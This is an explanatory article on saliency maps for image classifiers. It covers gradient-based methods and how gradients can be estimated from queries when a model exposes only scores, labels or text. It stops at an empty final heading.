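# Saliency maps for image classifiers that reveal only labels or text

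## What is a saliency map, and what does it need from the model?

A saliency map is an image-sized array of numbers that measure how much each pixel or region matters to a chosen output of an image model. People usually view it as a heatmap over the photograph, brighter where the output depends more on the picture. Such a map can help an engineer find out whether a classifier that labels a photograph "cow" is responding to the animal or to the grass around it. Many of the best-known maps are computed from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Computing the gradient requires access to the network itself, not just the ability to send it images, and many deployed systems return only a class name or a sentence.

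### From a class score to a map

Take a photograph of a goldfish and a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Write the photograph as a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel in each colour channel; a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. For every class $c$ the network computes a class score $S_c(x)$, and its answer is the class with the highest one:

$$\text{class}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{c}\, S_c(x)$$

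A class score can be a raw score or a probability. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of "goldfish" therefore rises when the raw goldfish score goes up, but also when the raw scores of other classes go down. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images typical of a class.

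The same paper gave deep networks their plain gradient map. Suppose first that the score were linear, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The size of the weight $w_i$ would then say how much the value $x_i$ counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + g \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad g = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

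So the gradient $g$ acts as the weights within a small neighbourhood of $x_0$. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure also used to train networks, computes all 150,528 derivatives in one backward pass. The saliency map contains, for each pixel, the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels.

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by converting them into boxes around objects and entering a 2013 localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, a decent result for a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which was not restricted to image labels in training, had an error of 29.9%. These scores measure how well a method locates objects, which is different from faithfulness. A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, whether or not it looks sensible to people. If a network recognises goldfish by their bowls, a faithful map should highlight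 the bowl.

Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offered an explanation. They moved from one image to another along a line so short that a person could not tell the two ends apart, and the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply on the way, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. If the slope at one exact point is partly an accident of that point, an average over the neighbourhood should be more meaningful. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

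$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + z_i), \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth. On Inception v3, an image classifier of the time, the maps looked best with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than about 50 noisy copies changed little. *AdaptGrad* (2024) later reported that some noisy copies fall outside the range of valid pixel values and add noise of their own to the map, in a proportion as high as 12.62%.

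### Why a deciding pixel can have almost no gradient

Averaging nearby slopes does not help much when all of them are small. Consider a toy classifier with a single input, the brightness $x$ of one pixel, running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a sigmoid for its score:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(20x - 10)}}$$

A black pixel scores 0.00005 and a white one 0.99995. The pixel is the model's only input, so it determines the output entirely. Yet the slope at $x = 1$ (white) is about 0.0009, so a plain gradient map gives the white pixel almost no importance. The slope is large only near $x = 0.5$, where it reaches 5. SmoothGrad with 15% noise raises the value at $x = 1$ only to about 0.04.

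This flattening is usually called saturation. Cai and Wunder (2024) also use a sigmoid in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, and they warn that saturation is a problem even for people without access to the network. If they estimate the gradient from queries (images sent to the model and the answers it returns), the estimate will be as flat as the exact gradient in the same region, and making it more accurate would only bring it closer to the misleading value.

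Real networks saturate as well. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an experiment that scaled the pixel intensities of thirty random ImageNet photographs up from zero and tracked the probability an Inception network gave the top class. The curve flattened for every image, and for most by about 20% of full intensity. That network is long obsolete, but the problem applies to slopes in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, still lists every purely local method as vulnerable and gives an example in which the output changes by 0.993 while the slope at the input is 0.034.

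Cai and Wunder put the failure down to a missing reference point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, supplies one. It compares the image with a baseline image $x'$, such as an all-black one, that stands for the absence of evidence, and adds up the gradient along the straight line between the two:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

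In the toy case the line from black to white crosses the steep stretch, and the pixel receives 0.9999, which is the whole change in the score. In general the values over all the pixels add up to the difference between the two scores:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along a line, and it requires a continuous score. Sundararajan and colleagues state this condition in a footnote, and it hardly matters until the score is unavailable.

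In practice, a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of it. They advise comparing the total with the score difference and adding points if the two disagree. In the toy example, where the correct answer is 1, two points give 2.5 and twenty give 0.9999.

The baseline should score near zero for the class and carry no signal of its own. A black image and an image of pure noise both meet these conditions. But with a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives every black pixel an attribution of zero. The map would therefore never mark a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier could recognise it.

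The case for integrated gradients has weakened since the method was introduced. The 2017 paper presented the straight-line path as the uniquely justified one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, though it supplies different sets of axioms that do single the method out. Completeness alone does not justify the straight-line path, since methods that follow other paths from baseline to image also satisfy it, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) reports a more serious problem. The flat stretches of the path contribute almost nothing in the toy example, but in a real network their gradients can dominate the total, and those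 gradients are noisier and less faithful than the rest. Restricting the path to the part where the output really changes keeps completeness approximately true and often produces a substantially different map.

Because one image can have several saliency maps, people want a way to compare them. The two usual metrics, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also presents a method for making maps by masking parts of the image, without using gradients. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, so lower is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred canvas, and higher is better. Tests in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggest that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. Both metrics require a class probability at every step, so a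 user who cannot see the model's class scores loses both the map and the standard way to evaluate it.

### Four levels of access

All the maps so far are made by choosing a number that the model computes from the image, differentiating it with respect to the pixels, and combining the gradients into an array. The last step is arithmetic that works for any model, but the first two depend on what the model reveals.

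| What the user can read | Choosing a number | Differentiating it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Class score | Backpropagation |
| Class scores | Class score | Fails: no backward pass |
| Hard label | Fails: a name without a degree | Fails: no backward pass, and a label coded as 0 or 1 has no useful slope |
| Free text | Fails: a sentence is not a number | Fails: no backward pass, and a number computed from the text has no useful slope |

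The literature tends to group the last three rows together. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) sorts methods into those that use gradients, those that use a network's internal features, and those that use only forward passes, which it calls black-box methods. These black-box methods still need a real-valued output for every image. Petsiuk and colleagues also assume a confidence score, as do Cai and Wunder, who call this query-level access. A method described as "black-box" in a paper's title may therefore not run on a service that returns only one word.

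A user who sees only class scores can still evaluate $S_c$ at any image, and its slopes still exist. The user loses only the ability to compute those slopes with the chain rule, which must pass through every layer of the network. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out that a single closed module is enough to block it.

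A hard label, the single top class returned without any score, does more damage. The obvious way to make a number of it is to write $h(x) = 1$ if the model answers "goldfish" and $h(x) = 0$ if it answers anything else. Suppose the hidden scores are 0.62 for goldfish and 0.30 for the runner-up. The scores vary continuously with the pixels, so a small enough change to the image, in any direction, leaves goldfish ahead. Around this image $h$ is constant. Nudge value $i$ by a small $\varepsilon$, writing $e_i$ for a change in that value alone, and the slope is

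$$\frac{h(x + \varepsilon e_i) - h(x)}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1 - 1}{\varepsilon} = 0$$

and the same goes for every other pixel. It also goes for any image that the model confidently calls something else, with $0 - 0$ on top. The exceptions are images where goldfish ties exactly with another class for first place. There $h$ jumps between 0 and 1, the quotient grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and no derivative exists. Such ties normally form thin boundaries between the regions of different classes, with no volume of their own. So the label is a step function of the pixels, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

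Fel observes that ordinary networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, are not strictly differentiable either. A ReLU produces kinks, where the slope changes abruptly but the output stays continuous. Integrated gradients still works across these kinks, but not for a hard label, which changes only in jumps.

All three methods return a blank map for $h$. The plain gradient map is zero at every pixel. SmoothGrad averages zeros, since a randomly perturbed copy has zero probability of landing exactly on a boundary. Integrated gradients adds zeros along the line from the baseline, so every pixel gets 0 even though $h$ rises from 0 for the black image to 1 for the goldfish. Completeness fails by that full difference of 1 because $h$ violates the continuity condition in the footnote. The toy classifier shows how this relates to saturation. As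 the 20 and the 10 in its formula grow in the same ratio, the rise narrows around $x = 0.5$. Integrated gradients still assigns the pixel a value close to 1, but computing it takes more and more points along the line. In the limit, the sigmoid becomes a step and the value drops to 0.

Free text gives a human reader more information than a label, but it can't be differentiated, because there is no way to subtract "a goldfish in a bowl" from "an orange fish". Models that write text do compute a probability for each next word, which Petsiuk and colleagues count as a usable score. The difficulty arises when a service doesn't return that probability. If the model always gives the same answer to the same image, converting the text to a number doesn't help, because any number computed from the text alone stays constant until the wording changes and then jumps.

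Zhang and colleagues separate the two problems that follow from this. The first is how to get a gradient without backpropagation, which is the only problem for a user who can read class scores. The second is which number to differentiate when the model returns only a label or a sentence. A user who sees only that output has to solve both problems, and must get a gradient from a quantity that changes only in jumps.

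## How can a gradient be estimated from queries when the model returns scores?

A user who can read class scores could estimate the gradient with a finite difference, the same quotient that came out as zero for a hard label. Let $S$ be the score of the chosen class. The change in $S$ after a small nudge to one pixel value, divided by the size of the nudge, approximates the slope for that value. Estimating the whole gradient this way takes 150,529 queries for the 224 by 224 goldfish photograph, and each nudge shifts the score so little that the change may vanish when a service rounds its answer. The estimators in this section instead add random noise to many pixels at once and identify the noise patterns that go with high scores.

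### Moving the derivative onto the noise

Add independent Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and take the average score over all possible draws. This gives a smoothed score, where $\mu$ is the probability density of the noise:

$$\bar S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(x+z)\big] = \int S(x+z)\,\mu(z)\,dz$$

Differentiating this with respect to $x$ seems to require the slope of $S$, which the user doesn't have. A change of variables gets around that. Put $u = x + z$:

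$$\bar S(x) = \int S(u)\,\mu(u-x)\,du$$

Now $x$ appears only inside the density, and the user knows the density, having chosen the noise. For Gaussian noise, $\nabla_x\, \mu(u-x) = \mu(u-x)\,(u-x)/\sigma^2$. Putting this into the integral and changing the variable back gives

$$\nabla \bar S(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(x+z)\,z\big] \;\approx\; \hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x+z_i)\,z_i$$

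The right-hand side is the likelihood-ratio estimator. It multiplies each noise pattern by the score the noisy image received and averages the products. If copies with a brighter tail fin tend to score higher as goldfish, the fin's pixels get positive values in the estimate. The name comes from the general form, in which the factor $z/\sigma^2$ becomes $-\nabla \ln \mu(z)$, the negative gradient of the noise's log-likelihood.

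Evolution strategies, which are optimisers that scatter random copies around a candidate solution, weight each copy by how well it does, and step in the weighted direction, use the same average. Cai and Wunder take their derivation from that literature. Zhang and colleagues distinguish evolution strategies from the likelihood-ratio method by where the noise enters a network during training (the weights for evolution strategies, the neurons' outputs for the likelihood-ratio method), but the formulas are the same when Gaussian noise is added to the image itself. A saliency method leaves the image unchanged and uses the step that an optimiser would have taken as the map.

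The likelihood-ratio estimator $\hat g$ estimates a signed SmoothGrad map. Its target is the gradient of the smoothed score, which for a well-behaved score equals the average of the gradients at the noisy copies, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla S(x+z)]$. SmoothGrad estimates the same average when the signs are kept, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes signed SmoothGrad as the exact gradient of a smoothed model. This average approaches the plain gradient only as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero.

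For the equality to hold, a "well-behaved" score must not jump. Zhang and colleagues prove the equality for a score that is differentiable almost everywhere, provided that the score times the noise density fades to zero far from the image. Any probability meets the second condition because it never exceeds 1. But the proof integrates a derivative over the whole space and sets the result equal to the values at infinity, and this step fails if the score jumps. For example, a step function satisfies both conditions, but its slopes average to zero, while $\hat g$ generally does not. Cai and Wunder assume a continuously differentiable function, which is stricter than necessary because the equality also holds for ReLU networks, whose scores have kinks. The change-of-variables derivation above never uses the slope of $S$, so $\hat g$ estimates the gradient of $\bar S$ for any bounded score, smooth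 or not.

### Why the score's size gets in the way

The estimator is right on average, but a single average of $n$ products can lie far from its expectation. Suppose the score is linear near the image, with gradient $g$. The variance analysis in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues then comes down to this, for one pixel value $i$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_i) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{S(x)^2}{\sigma^2} + \|g\|^2 + g_i^2\right]$$

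The term $\|g\|^2$ arises because all pixels change together, so the other pixels' effects on the score interfere with the estimate for pixel $i$. The term $S(x)^2/\sigma^2$ does not depend on the gradient; adding 5 to every score would increase it without changing any slope. The noise typically moves the score by $\sigma\|g\|$. If the score is 0.9 and the noise typically moves it by 0.1, the second term is 81 times the first. Shrinking $\sigma$ to get closer to the plain gradient increases this ratio.

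The cure costs one query. Because the noise averages to zero, subtracting the unperturbed score $S(x)$ from every answer leaves the expectation alone and removes the size term:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[S(x+z_i) - S(x)\big]\,z_i$$

This is also a finite difference, but along random directions instead of single pixels. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) used a version of it in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* to explain classifiers of tabular data using only their class probabilities. They drew the directions from a sphere.

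Mirrored noise, which Cai and Wunder use, removes the size term in another way. It queries each noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2} \big[S(x+z_j) - S(x-z_j)\big]\,z_j$$

The common part of the two scores cancels, and so does any symmetric curvature around the image. But $n$ queries now explore only $n/2$ directions, so on a purely linear score, mirrored noise needs about twice as many queries as subtraction for the same accuracy.

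In the one-pixel sigmoid example from the discussion of saturation, the score at the white pixel is 0.99995 and the averaged gradient with 15% noise is about 0.04. With 1,000 queries, the plain estimator has a standard error of 0.21, so even the sign of its estimate is only slightly more reliable than chance. Subtracting the unperturbed score reduces the standard error to 0.015, as does using 500 mirrored pairs, but neither helps with saturation.

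### How many queries an image needs

With the size term gone, only the interference remains, and for a linear score one can work out how good the estimated map is. Turn the coordinates so that the first axis points along $g$. Each noise pattern has a component $\sigma a_i$ along that axis and components $\sigma b_i$ along the $d-1$ others, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. The score difference depends only on $a_i$, so the estimate has

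$$\text{component along } g:\;\; \|g\|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i^2 \approx \|g\|, \qquad \text{each other component}:\;\; \|g\|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i b_i$$

Each of the other components has mean zero and variance $\|g\|^2/n$. There are about $d$ of them, so together they contribute a squared length of $\|g\|^2 d/n$. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, follows from the right-angled triangle these two parts form:

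$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}$$

Zhang and colleagues measured how similar their estimates were to the gradient from backpropagation. The table lists their measurements beside the formula's values for $d = 150{,}528$.

| Queries | Linear formula | Zhang and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 7.8% |
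| 10,000 | 25.0% | 11.4% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 20.5% |

The two agree at 1,000 queries and then diverge. One would expect a shortfall at large $n$ with a real network. More queries bring the estimate closer to the averaged gradient, which differs from the gradient at the clean image, so the similarity levels off below 1. The noise in the main experiments had a variance of 1.0. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that would obscure the image. On the standardised scale common for ImageNet networks, the noise's standard deviation is a little over a fifth of the range, near the upper end of what looked best for SmoothGrad. The size term may add to the shortfall, since the published formula doesn't subtract the unperturbed score. But this term may be small, because the pseudocode weights the noise by the classification loss instead of the score, and the loss is close to zero for an image the model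 classifies with confidence.

The figure for 10 queries is harder to explain. Any such estimate is a weighted sum of the $n$ noise patterns, and $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions capture on average only a fraction $n/d$ of a fixed vector's squared length. For 10 patterns, that limits the similarity to about 0.8%, whatever the weights. The reported 2.6% suggests that the comparison involved fewer than 150,528 independent values, or that the maps were processed in some way the paper doesn't describe. The column is better read as a rough trend than as data for fitting a curve.

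Random noise does not remove the dependence on dimension. Finite differences on 1,000 randomly chosen pixel values would also reach a similarity of about 8% on a linear score. With 150,529 queries, they would recover the gradient exactly, while random noise would reach only 71%. Noise does provide smoothing and a signal that survives rounding, because moving all the values together changes the score by about 388 times as much as moving a typical single value. The error bound that Dhurandhar and colleagues give has the same dependence on dimension. Its leading term grows as $(q+d)/q$ for $q$ random directions, which is manageable for a loan application with twenty fields.

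### Does noise in blocks help?

Since interference from other pixels is the trouble, an obvious remedy is to disturb fewer of them at a time. Zhang and colleagues pick a random rectangle, add noise only inside it, and leave the rest of the photograph alone. If $J_i$ is the mask of the $i$-th rectangle, with 1 inside and 0 outside, and every pixel has the same probability $q$ of falling inside, the estimator becomes

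$$\hat g^{\,\text{block}} = \frac{1}{nq\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x + J_i \odot z_i)\,(J_i \odot z_i)$$

The reported similarities rise as the blocks shrink, from 14.8% for blocks of half the image size to 22.1% at 30% and 38.5% at 10%. Zhang and colleagues give no query count for the blockwise results, so the results can't be compared directly with the 11.4% that full-image noise achieved with 10,000 queries. Their proof that blocks reduce the variance also assumes that each pixel receives noise equally often with either method. With blocks covering a tenth of the image, a given pixel receives noise in only one query out of ten, so meeting that condition takes ten times as many queries.

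A user pays for total queries. Redoing the appendix's calculation with $n$ equal for both methods gives, approximately,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_i^{\,\text{block}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{S(x)^2}{q\,\sigma^2} + \frac{2g_i^2}{q} + \sum_{k\neq i} g_k^2\right]$$

Adding noise in blocks multiplies the interference in each query by $q$, but each pixel also gets proportionally fewer useful queries, so the interference sum is the same as with full-image noise. The other two terms grow by a factor of $1/q$. This hardly matters for the pixel's own gradient, but it does matter for the size term unless the score is subtracted first. For a linear score and the same total number of queries, blocks don't improve the estimate, and they make the published form of the estimator somewhat worse.

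There are two possible explanations for the 38.5%. One is that the total numbers of queries were unequal. By the linear formula, reaching 38.5% takes about 26,000 queries, and the rise from 14.8% to 38.5%, a factor of 2.6, is close to the factor of about 2.2 that five times as many queries would produce. The other is that real networks are not linear. Noise over the whole photograph moves the input far from the image under study, whereas noise in a tenth of it leaves most of the scene intact, so the averaged gradient stays closer to the plain one. That would be a real advantage, but it comes from reduced bias, and the proof is about variance. Repeating the experiment with equal total numbers of queries would distinguish the two explanations.

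### GEEX: one budget for the path and the noise

Integrated gradients is the usual remedy for saturation, but the simplest way to combine it with estimated gradients is to make a separate estimate at each point on the path, which takes many queries. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues list, 50 points on the path and 1,000 noisy copies per estimate, one map would need 50,000 queries.

Cai and Wunder presented a cheaper combination, called GEEX, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Nobody needs an accurate gradient at each point of the path, only an accurate total. So GEEX draws a fresh random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the noise patterns it samples, and merges the two sums into one:

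$$\xi = \frac{x - x'}{N\sigma^2} \odot \sum_{i=1}^{N} S\big(x' + \alpha_i(x - x') + \epsilon_i\big)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline image and $N$ is the total number of queries, 5,000 in all their experiments. The user no longer has to divide a budget between path points and noisy copies, and the path has no gaps between points where a steep stretch could be missed. Mirrored noise suits this design because every position is new, so subtracting the unperturbed score would also take two queries per position.

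Cai and Wunder also claim completeness for GEEX, given enough queries, but it holds only approximately. Their proof drops the higher-order terms of a Taylor expansion, and those terms do not vanish for noise of a fixed size. For the score $S(x) = x^3$, the estimator's expectation is $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$, while the true gradient is $3x^2$. The attributions actually add up to the difference between the two smoothed scores, $\bar S(x) - \bar S(x')$, which is close to $S(x) - S(x')$ when noise barely changes the average score at either $x$ or $x'$.

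On ImageNet photographs they make a further concession and blur the noise patterns slightly, so that neighbouring pixels change together. This breaks the assumption of independent noise, and they call it a trade-off between usefulness and correctness. Its effect is easy to work out for a linear score. If the noise has covariance matrix $C$, the average of score times noise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot z)\,z\big] = C g$$

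For independent noise, $C$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity, so dividing $Cg$ by $\sigma^2$ gives $g$. For blurred noise, $Cg$ is a blurred gradient, which lacks fine detail but has fewer independent quantities to estimate.

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX with a deletion score that measures the area over the curve, so higher is better, unlike in the RISE version. They replaced deleted pixels with either the baseline or random Gaussian values. For black-box comparisons, they used RISE and LIME, giving both the same number of queries, 5,000. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers for images with some segments switched off.

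| Method | Needs gradients | MNIST digits, baseline | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| GEEX | no | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| RISE | no | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| LIME | no | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | yes | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Raw estimated gradient | no | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Random order | no | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

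Dimension explains much of this table. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 2,500 mirrored pairs should give a similarity of about 0.87 on a linear score. On MNIST, the raw estimated gradient matches SmoothGrad, and GEEX slightly beats integrated gradients, an advantage Cai and Wunder attribute to its smoother coverage of the path. The Inception v3 network they used for ImageNet takes 268,203 values per image, so the same number of pairs should give a similarity of only about 0.10 before any blurring. On ImageNet, GEEX falls behind integrated gradients but gets closer as the number of queries grows. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that black-box explanations can become as good as white-box ones, held for small greyscale images.

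However, the gap between 0.80 for GEEX and 0.38 for the raw estimated gradient exaggerates what the path contributes. GEEX and integrated gradients multiply their result by $x - x'$, and the baseline version of the test replaces pixels with $x'$. These methods therefore give zero to any pixel that already equals its baseline value, and deleting such a pixel changes nothing. The raw gradient lacks the factor $x - x'$. With Gaussian replacement, which matches the methods less closely, the gap shrinks to 0.91 against 0.73. Even so, the raw estimate does no better than deleting pixels in random order.

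### Can an estimated gradient beat the true one?

Zhang and colleagues report the opposite of that last result. On 1,000 ImageNet validation images, they drew four kinds of gradient-based map for four networks, once with backpropagation and once with estimated gradients. The maps made with estimated gradients scored better in all 32 comparisons. The table lists deletion scores (lower is better) and then insertion scores (higher is better) for the networks with the oldest and newest designs.

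| Map | ResNet-18, true gradient | ResNet-18, estimated | ViT-B, true gradient | ViT-B, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 15.7 / 58.2 | 15.4 / 58.7 | 18.3 / 65.2 | 18.0 / 65.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 13.9 / 60.9 | 12.4 / 61.3 | 17.4 / 67.9 | 16.6 / 68.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.9 / 62.2 | 10.3 / 64.8 | 15.1 / 70.0 | 14.3 / 72.5 |

With 8,000 queries, RISE scored 13.3 / 60.3 on ResNet-18 and 16.5 / 67.3 on ViT-B. It did better than the plain gradient maps on both networks but worse than integrated gradients.

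A map that points less than 40% of the way towards the true gradient can explain the model better than the true gradient does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the injected noise, which they say smooths the map and makes it capture more robust features. Two other papers independently support the idea that smoothing helps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares plain gradients with SmoothGrad using 50 copies and 15% noise, both computed with real gradients. SmoothGrad raises one localisation score from 0.556 to 0.789 and lowers a pixel-flipping score, where lower is better, from 5.91 to 5.17, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) gets a similar benefit without any noise, by filtering the high spatial frequencies out of true gradients, and finds that the filtered maps can rival those of black-box methods.

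The amount of noise also matters. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) treats the noise as a frequency filter and derives a noise scale at which averaged squared gradients recover the most information about the classifier. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups noise averaging with other methods that replace the model with a smooth surrogate. It describes their common purpose as better visual quality, but a map can look better without being more faithful.

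The published table can help separate the effect of smoothing from that of estimation. As the derivation showed, an estimated plain gradient approximates a SmoothGrad map, and Zhang and colleagues used the same noise variance of 1.0 for both. The estimated plain gradient and the true-gradient SmoothGrad therefore have nearly the same target (blockwise noise disturbs the image a little less) and differ mainly in the sampling error of the estimate. On ResNet-18, the estimate scores 15.4 / 58.7 and true SmoothGrad scores 13.9 / 60.9. True SmoothGrad is better on all four networks and on both metrics. These results are consistent with the smoothing explanation, and they suggest that estimation error makes the maps somewhat worse. However, the estimated plain gradients beat the true plain gradients by only 0.1 to 0.7 points, and the table has no error bars.

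It is still odd that estimating the gradient does so little harm. At a pixel-by-pixel similarity of 8%, or even 38%, most of the map is sampling error. Perhaps the errors are independent from pixel to pixel while the useful part of the gradient is not. If the values within a patch of goldfish share a sign, adding them up strengthens the signal faster than the error, and a map that is nearly worthless for single pixels can still mark the right region. Deletion and insertion order individual pixels, though, and Cai and Wunder's raw estimates did no better than random order with 5,000 copies, five times the number Zhang and colleagues list. Their network, noise and way of deleting pixels all differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. There appears to be no published replication that would settle the matter, so for now the ImageNet claim for raw estimated gradients deserves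 less confidence than the 32 wins suggest.

The choice of metric also adds some doubt. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues name distribution shift as a major concern with tests such as deletion and insertion, which alter the input and observe the output.

### Fewer directions instead of more queries

The successors from 2025 mostly keep the same estimator but change the space in which it works. If the noise varies in only $k$ directions, the similarity between the estimate and the part of the gradient within those directions is about $\sqrt{n/(n+k)}$ after $n$ queries. With 1,000 queries, the similarity rises from 8% over all the pixels to 95% over 100 directions, but the map then gives no information about the directions left out.

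In *GEFA*, Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025) extend GEEX from images to any type of input by applying it in a proxy space that stands in for the raw input. They also prove that their estimates are unbiased for Shapley values, a connection GEEX lacked. Shapley values divide the score among the features, giving each its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Ordinary sampling methods for Shapley values query the model with and without a feature and keep only the difference. GEFA avoids what its abstract calls potential information waste in that step, and it scores better than these methods in the paper's own evaluations.

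Kim, Chung and colleagues (2025) choose the directions with a generative model. Their method, FreeMCG, described in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, replaces pixel noise with variants of the photograph produced by a diffusion model, so that every query is close to a natural image. The covariance of those variants multiplies the gradient, as $C$ does in the formula for blurred noise, but here $C$ describes how natural images vary and not merely that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. With plain gradients, the direction in which the score rises fastest is often an adversarial pattern, a change that affects the network's output but means nothing to a person. FreeMCG addresses this problem, which more queries alone would not fix. However, its map also depends on the diffusion model, so if the classifier relies on a watermark that the diffusion model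 never varies, the watermark will be missing from the map.

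## What can a bare label reveal about the gradient?

A service that returns nothing but "goldfish" can still feed the likelihood-ratio estimator. Take the step function $h$ again, which is 1 when the model answers "goldfish" and 0 otherwise. Add Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, many times over, and count how often the answer is still "goldfish". That frequency estimates the smoothed label probability:

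$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x+z)\big]$$

A small shift of the photograph carries a few more noisy copies across the boundary between "goldfish" and the other labels, or a few less, so $p$ changes gradually where $h$ jumps. The derivation for scores never used the model's slope, so it holds for labels too:

$$\nabla p(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+z)\,z\big]$$

Learning theorists use the same device. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) estimates gradients from labels that need not be differentiable by smoothing them first. It then shows that a rule that fits the smoothed labels also fits the original ones if the rule has bounded Gaussian surface area, meaning that not too much of its boundary lies where Gaussian data are likely to fall. But this guarantee applies to errors averaged over many inputs, while a saliency map concerns one photograph, where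 $p$ and $h$ can behave very differently.

### The gradient of a different function

The proof by Zhang and colleagues, which equates the estimator's expectation with the average gradient at the noisy copies, breaks down at the label's jump: that average is zero, but the estimator returns $\nabla p$. A single pixel shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the label changes when the pixel falls by $m$, so that a noisy copy keeps its label if $z > -m$. The proof assumes that the derivative of $h(x+z)\,\mu(z)$, where $\mu$ is the noise density, integrates to zero. Adding up the slopes on either side of the jump gives instead

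$$\int_{-m}^{\infty} \mu'(z)\,dz = -\mu(m)$$

The missing amount, $\mu(m)$, is the density of the noise at the boundary, and it is also exactly the slope of $p$. So the term that the proof loses is the whole of the signal. With many pixels it becomes an integral over the boundary surface $B$:

$$\nabla p(x) = \int_{B} \mathbf{n}(u)\,\mu(u-x)\,dA(u)$$

Here $\mathbf{n}(u)$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at $u$, pointing into the goldfish region. A saliency map made from labels is thus an average of these vectors, weighted by how much noise reaches each part of the boundary, and does not depend on the model's gradient at the photograph.

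Zhang and colleagues recommend a small $\sigma$ for scores, because the averaged gradient then approaches the true one. For labels, $\sigma$ should be larger, because with a small $\sigma$ almost none of the noise reaches the boundary and the gradient of $p$ vanishes.

### What a label costs in queries

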